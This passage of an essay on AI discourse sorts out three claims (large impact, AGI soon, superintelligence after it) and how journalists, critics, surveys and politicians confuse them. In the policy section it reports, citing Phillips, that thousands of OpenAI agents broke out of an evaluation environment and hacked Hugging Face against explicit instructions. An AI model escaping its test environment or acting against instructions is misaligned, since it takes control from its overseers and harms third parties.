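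The wording could also make the positions look like steps on a ladder even if people's opinions aren't ordered that way. If the survey asked whether AGI and superintelligence would each arrive by 2045, anyone who said yes to superintelligence would have to say yes to AGI, because a superintelligence can do everything that AGI can. Perfectly consistent answers would show only that people had understood the questions. To learn anything about their opinions, the researcher would have to ask whether superintelligence will follow AGI, whenever AGI arrives.

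The published results of the surveys described here don't include the table this test needs. Müller and Bostrom asked everyone about both human-level AI and superintelligence, but they reported the answers separately and didn't ask how large AI's effects would be. Grace and colleagues have released their anonymised data, which could support part of the test. In their survey, 282 people answered the question about superintelligence, and probably fewer than 200 of those also gave a date for machines that can do every task. Grace and colleagues asked those people whether the effects would be good or bad, but not how large.

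LEAP comes closest. Its members answered questions about both impact and AGI in spring 2026, although the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives the results separately. An earlier round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, was about whether AI that improves AI would lead to an explosion of capabilities. That is close enough to the superintelligence claim for a first attempt, though not identical. Since many of the same people answer each round, the institute could match their answers and replace the invented numbers with real ones.

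## Why the positions are mistaken for one another

Karger and colleagues asked experts separately how good AI will get and what it would do to the economy, so they could tell the two views apart. People arguing in public rarely ask such questions. They assign a speaker to a camp after hearing a sentence or two, then argue against the camp's views. In December 2024 a journalist treated AI's critics as a single camp, and several of them wrote back to say what they believed.

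### "Fake and sucks" or "real and dangerous"

In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, written just after he attended a Berkeley conference for engineers, safety researchers and officials, Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. One, mostly outsiders who post on social networks and write newsletters, thinks "AI is fake and sucks". The other, mostly people who build or study AI systems, thinks it is "real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second camp.

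By "real" he meant a genuine innovation that would probably support a large and profitable industry. His evidence was ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year, and a list of uses that ranged from detecting tuberculosis in a patient's voice to piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. He also set out an argument for the other camp:

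1. Language models predict text and don't understand concepts as people do, so they can't become superintelligent.
2. Making the models bigger has begun to bring diminishing returns.
3. These limits are permanent.
4. Silicon Valley will therefore probably never earn back its investment.

Newton added a conclusion that he said people rarely state: superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever", and language models will fade like NFTs, the digital collectibles that briefly sold for high prices. He associated this view with Gary Marcus but conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

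Someone could accept all four numbered steps and still think AI will transform work. A technology can change how millions of people do their jobs even if it loses its investors' money, stops improving and never becomes superintelligent. Only the comparison with NFTs contradicts the impact claim.

Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that the view wasn't his. He always says that AGI will come, just not soon, and had told Newton so by email. He thinks language models are "wildly overrated" but already dangerous, because people can use them for propaganda and because they discriminate in employment, insurance and housing. He also accused Newton of assuming that a stupid AI can't be dangerous. That was an unfair reading, since Newton's essay ends by saying that both crowds agree AI could go very badly.

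The journalism professor David Karpf admitted that he has said versions of "AI is fake and it sucks" online, usually while laughing at a headline. But in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he distinguishes two ways a technology can do harm. It can work as intended, at a scale that produces results nobody expected, or it can work badly and still be built into important institutions. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a network of sensors meant to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Early critics assumed it worked and worried about privacy, but an audit in New York later found that it wasted officers' time. Karpf's main worry about generative AI is this second kind of harm, so he thinks it is dangerous because it falls short of its advertising.

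The fullest answer came from Benjamin Riley, a self-described sceptic who writes about AI in education. He listed nine kinds of sceptic in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* and asked whether nearly all of them think AI is fake or think it sucks.

| Kind of sceptic | Examples | Main concern | Fake, or sucks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | Bigger language models alone won't reason and generalise as people do | No |
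| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy | Fluent language doesn't prove understanding | No |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Ted Chiang | What AI does to human expression | No |
| Education sceptics | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | Students letting AI do their thinking | No |
| Scholars around Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR | Gebru, Emily Bender | Technology as a tool of oppression | No |
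| "Neo-Luddites" | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | The business model and its effect on workers | "Kind of" |
| Sceptics of doom | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Exaggerated fear of extinction | No |
| Technical sceptics | Simon Willison, Sean Trott | What the models can and can't do | No |
| Gary Marcus | Himself | Several of the above | Not asked |

Riley pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus. Newton named Zitron and the newsletter Pivot to AI, both of which Riley counts as neo-Luddite. Newton had apparently mistaken that group's opinion for everyone's.

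The word "fake" in Riley's question is also ambiguous, as "overhyped" is. He says the scholars around DAIR "absolutely do not believe that AI is fake", because they see the power of AI and the companies behind it as significant. Yet Bender and Alex Hanna published a book called *The AI Con*. Both descriptions can be true if Riley is talking about AI's influence and Bender and Hanna about its ability.

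Here is where the participants stood on the three claims, as far as their essays reveal it:

| | Large impact | AGI is near | Superintelligence will follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "fake and sucks" camp, as Newton describes it | No | No | Unlikely soon, "if ever" |
| Newton | Yes | Undecided | Undecided, but wants people to plan for it |
| Marcus | Yes, much of it harmful | No | Doesn't say, but calls concern about it legitimate |
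| Karpf | Yes, partly through products that don't work | Doubtful | Doesn't believe Sam Altman's promise of a "digital God" within a few years |
| Riley | Yes, at least in education | Doesn't say | Doesn't say |

All four writers accept the impact claim, which "real" and "fake" seem to be about. Newton's figures for users and spending therefore supported a claim his opponents mostly didn't dispute. He and Marcus disagreed about whether more data and computing power would turn language models into AGI, but that question is easy to miss when writers are divided into two camps.

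Newton's optimism about progress has held up better than Marcus's doubts. Marcus wrote in that reply that nobody had come close to solving GPT-3's weaknesses, including mathematical reasoning, but within two years AI was proving famous conjectures. That doesn't make the division accurate, though, because Newton can be right about the technology and still misreport what the other side thinks.

### One word, several meanings

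Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He means a collective system that regulates itself, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), and he compares it to the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that the Earth and its living things form such a system. Someone could agree with him and still believe that no AI will ever outdo the best chemists. But someone who heard only that superintelligence is already here would think Weyl's position on AI went well beyond Mowshowitz's.

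Smaller differences are harder to spot. Mowshowitz says that superintelligence means AI takes your job and then the next job you try. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Three AI Pills* replies that an AI which "merely does all of the jobs", including new ones, falls short of superintelligence and is closer to AGI. If a system put everyone out of work, the two could disagree about whether it was superintelligent, much as people disagreed in September about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Adi's complaint about people who switch between "superintelligent" and "omnipotent" is about the same problem.

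Even the term "AI" is ambiguous. Newton said he meant generative AI, but Marcus suspects that some of the systems on Newton's list were built for a single purpose and either don't use generative AI or use it only as one component. If so, their success is poor evidence about chatbots.

### What AI does now and what it will do

Marcus spent years publishing questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. Newton took these as predictions that the failures would last, and pointed out that GPT-4 answered the same questions correctly. Marcus says he was describing general kinds of error, and that later models had probably seen his published examples in training. He told Newton by email that AI "WILL DEFINITELY improve".

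Newton's interpretation had some basis, because Marcus had also said that AI would "soon flame out". When someone lists AI's failures and also predicts its collapse, readers are likely to connect the two.

Some statements in the present tense are forecasts. Bender has written that training on the form of language "cannot in principle" teach a model meaning, which applies to every future model trained that way. The much weaker claim that "a language model predicts the next word" describes how a system works, and doesn't by itself imply anything about what next year's model will do.

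### "Not soon" and "never"

Newton summarises the sceptical conclusion as superintelligence being "unlikely to arrive any time soon", "if ever". Marcus accepts something like the first part and rejects the second. But his correction adds another confusion, because he replies that AGI will come and doesn't say what he expects after that.

Marcus made a similar point about progress in a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. He wrote that diminishing returns are not zero returns, and that no sceptic he knew of had said the models had stopped improving. Progress that slows can still reach the same point, but later.

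Surveys are misused in the same way. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that AI researchers widely dispute the belief that AGI is the next step for language models. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That is good evidence against one route to AGI, but a researcher who expects somebody to find a better method by 2030 could be among the 76% and still accept the AGI claim. Williams's distinction between direction and speed would help here, although this survey question concerns only the method.

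### Alarm is a poor measure of expectations

When OpenAI launched in 2015, it said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society. The institute quotes this to show that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction promote the same picture of an enormously powerful technology. That is a fair description of their forecasts, and Morris's table likewise puts "hype" and "doom" next to each other, but it doesn't mean the two groups want the same things.

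Other people are very worried about AI but expect much less of it. Grossman writes in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (2026) that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying, but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that people who overstate AI's abilities have encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. On his account, AI's limited ability is part of the reason it does so much harm.

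In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Many people then asked the technology journalist Brian Merchant whether AI would kill them. Merchant (2026) answers in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that it won't, but that they should worry about mass surveillance, software that companies sell to replace workers, and kill lists that AI draws up for the government. Merchant belongs neither with Coxon nor with people who think chatbots are toys, but readers would group him with Coxon if they judged by his level of alarm, and might group him with the chatbot skeptics if they judged by his answer about extinction. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment has noticed the reverse case, that Altman and Dario Amodei voice more extreme worries about jobs than some people on the left do.

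### Who gains from the claim

Many critics answer claims about AGI and superintelligence by asking why someone is making them. The literary scholar James O'Sullivan makes this argument at length in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He writes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it, and that by warning of catastrophe they make themselves look indispensable, attract money, and draw attention away from warehouse workers whom software already monitors and fires. He calls this "politics masked as predictions" and says the fundamental question is not whether AGI is coming, but "who benefits from making us believe it is".

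AI Now adds that the promise of AGI keeps investors funding the few companies that can afford the computing power, and excuses the harm done in the meantime. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's effect on the climate by saying that humans weren't going to solve climate change by themselves anyway. The Nation questions Altman's motives, asking why he threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over regulation if AI is really so dangerous.

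These writers have good reasons for suspicion, but it is a mistake to draw conclusions about AI from suspicion about a speaker. O'Sullivan says his proposals don't depend on whether AGI arrives, but elsewhere he refers to "imaginary future minds". Knowing who profits doesn't establish that those minds are imaginary.

A hypothetical example shows how a speaker's motive affects how much their statement counts as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, and then someone says it is.

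| Who says AGI is near | Chance they would say so if it is | Chance they would say so if it isn't | Your probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive raising money | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| An employee who gives up a job to say it | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| The same employee, if AI companies mostly hire believers | 40% | 30% | 36% |

The executive would probably say it whether or not it was true, so you learn almost nothing and your probability stays near 30%. It doesn't fall towards zero, because a self-interested statement isn't evidence that the opposite is true.

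The other rows are relevant to Coxon, who insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Resigning is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of accuracy, because, as Merchant points out, talk of extinction has been part of these companies' culture for years, and that talk probably attracts people who already believe it.

Motive is also too flexible an explanation. A commenter on Newport's *Dear AI Companies* observes that fossil fuel companies hid the harm their products did, whereas AI companies advertise theirs, and presumes that both want a higher share price. If hiding harm and advertising it both count as marketing, you can't learn much about the danger from either. Conduct is ambiguous too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge says that newcomers see executives building something they call potentially world-ending, and conclude that the executives are psychopaths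 or don't believe their own warnings. O'Sullivan himself describes another possibility, that the executives think somebody less careful will build it if they don't.

The best reply to the charge that AI warnings are hype is to look for people with less to gain. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for readers on the left, Phillips (2026) argues that the lesson of the boy who cried wolf is that wolves are real. Phillips points to the British government's AI Security Institute and to Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to banks. Both are useful sources for the claim that AI will have a major impact, but a central banker's fear for the payment system is much weaker evidence that superintelligence is coming.

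O'Sullivan's better argument rests on the record of past forecasts. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the date kept slipping. That is a reason to distrust such forecasts, whatever the forecaster's motive. Lately, however, the date has sometimes moved closer, as it did by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers.

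### Left and right

In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans accused the political left of refusing to take AI seriously. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes four left-leaning magazines that describe chatbots as devices for predicting words or rearranging old text, and the novelist Cory Doctorow's phrase "spicy autocomplete". Kagan-Kans compares this to climate denial. Carbon dioxide's 0.04% share of the atmosphere sounds too small to matter if you don't know how the gas absorbs infrared radiation. Similarly, "It only predicts the next word" makes a chatbot sound unimpressive if you don't consider what predicting that word well requires.

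Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that polls show Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions are stopping data centres, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. He also wondered whether people accuse the left of ignorance in order to change the terms of the debate, which applies the argument from motive to the left's critics.

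Both could be right, because Kagan-Kans was writing about what left-wing intellectuals think AI can do, while Merchant was writing about how many people share the left's objections to it. Catherine Bracy, who runs campaigns on technology in California, takes neither side on AGI. In *The Critics are Right*, she says whether AGI is near "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because AI is already reshaping society. She agrees with Kagan-Kans that dismissing the technology will reduce the left's influence.

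A historian who commented on the Transformer article says that most humanities scholars are upset about what AI has done to education, whatever they think of its abilities. Some say that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, but the historian considers this a way of coping with the end of the college essay.

A person's party is therefore an unreliable guide to which claims they accept. Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known socialist in American politics, warns about superintelligence. Kagan-Kans makes an exception for Sanders, and thinks politicians on the left are doing better on AI than its intellectuals. *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026) urges readers of The American Conservative not to let polarisation stop them from thinking carefully about AI.

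### Policy is not belief

President Donald Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 look like a change of mind. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). He also said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

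Only the September remark is mainly about what will happen, and it concerns extinction, which is not one of the three claims. The November remarks are about what governments should do. His worry about falling behind China suggests that he thinks AI matters a great deal, but neither that worry nor the name of a task force shows whether he expects superintelligence. A president who thought superintelligence was two years away, and wanted the United States to have it first, might oppose regulation in the same words as one who thought it was a fantasy.

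The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September is just as hard to read backwards. As Phillips outlines it, the bill would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI research until the country has a strict safety regime, and tell the government to seek international treaties. People could support or oppose it with either belief about superintelligence:

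| | Supports the bill | Opposes the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Expects superintelligence | Fears that it will kill people | Wants its benefits, or fears that China will build it first |
| Doubts superintelligence | Wants to restrain AI companies for other reasons | Thinks Congress should deal with existing harms |

Merchant doubts superintelligence and rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but he thinks the alarm may help the movement against the technology companies. Bracy attended a conference in New Orleans whose organisers described the guests as running from "Bernie to Bannon", meaning Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. Religious leaders, bereaved parents and campaigners, 97% of whom she had never met, agreed on a joint declaration about governing AI. They shared a set of values and did not need a common forecast.

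### How much policy requires AGI?

Mowshowitz claimed in August that accepting AGI is enough to support most measures then under serious consideration. *The Three AI Pills* lists these measures, and readers can test each one by identifying the weakest belief that would justify it.

| Measure | Weakest belief that supports it |
|---|---|
| Liability, transparency, auditing | AI products can do serious harm, even by working badly |
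| Safety tests and attempts to break models before release | Today's models can help attackers |
| Tests of models that companies use only internally | AI agents can already get out of their test environments |
| More research on making AI do what people intend | Today's agents sometimes disobey instructions |
| Enforcing export controls on chips | A lead in AI gives a country important power |
| Preparing for treaties or a slowdown | There is some chance of far more dangerous AI |
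| An international pause now | Superintelligence may be near and people can't yet control it |

The table supports Mowshowitz and also shows that most of these measures don't depend on the AGI claim either. The evidence for internal testing came this year when, as Phillips recounts, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face against explicit instructions. The AI Now Institute likewise says in *Artificial Power* that the industry's path leads to a bad future "whether or not the technology even works well".

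Preparing for treaties requires only a small probability. Marcus would bet heavily against rapid progress from language models, but he writes that even a 5% chance of being wrong justifies starting now, since a global treaty can take a decade. If preparing costs C and would prevent harm H should he turn out to be wrong, it is worthwhile when:

0.05 × H > C

The harm prevented has to be more than twenty times as great as what is given up to prevent it. That condition is easy to meet when a few years of diplomacy could prevent a catastrophe, but much harder when a pause would mean giving up new medicines.

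But accepting AGI isn't quite "enough" to make someone support a measure, because they also have to think that it works and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Mowshowitz treats the measures he lists as having small drawbacks and obvious benefits. AI Now thinks that talk of existential risk has contributed to an arms race with China and increasingly aggressive export controls, and The Nation suspects that the regulation Altman proposed would protect large companies from new competitors. Someone could share Mowshowitz's whole forecast and still oppose many of his measures for reasons like these.

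His claim is also slightly out of date. He was writing before Sanders and Casar announced their bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Except as a precaution, such a ban makes little sense to someone who accepts AGI but expects AI to stop there.

### Questions that separate the claims

Riley asked whether AI is fake, and the answer was nearly the same for every group he asked about. Other questions from these arguments distinguish the groups better.

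| Question | Suggested by | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Do you mean AI, or language models? | Marcus | Whether the person doubts the goal or only this method |
| Do you fear that it will work, or that people will rely on it when it doesn't? | Karpf | What they think of its ability, apart from its impact |
| Not soon, or never? | Marcus | Whether they dispute the date of AGI or its possibility |
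| Once AI equals the best people, what stops it there? | Mowshowitz | Whether they dispute superintelligence |
| Would you believe it from someone with nothing to gain? | Phillips | Whether they object to the claim or the speaker |
| Would you want the same law if AGI were fifty years away? | Bracy | Whether their politics depend on a forecast |

Mowshowitz's test, whether AI would also take the next job you trained for, does not distinguish people who accept superintelligence from those who accept only human-level AI. Someone who expects AI to match the best human at everything, but go no further, would also answer yes.

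These questions can distinguish the teacher, the roboticist and the engineer, who all say that AI is overhyped. The roboticist answers "not soon" when asked about AGI, and may have no view on what would stop progress after that. The engineer thinks AGI is five years off, so only the question about what would stop progress there reveals her doubt. The teacher says that chatbots make things up and people rely on them anyway. This doesn't show whether she accepts the impact claim, so someone would have to ask her how many employers she expects to make the same mistake.
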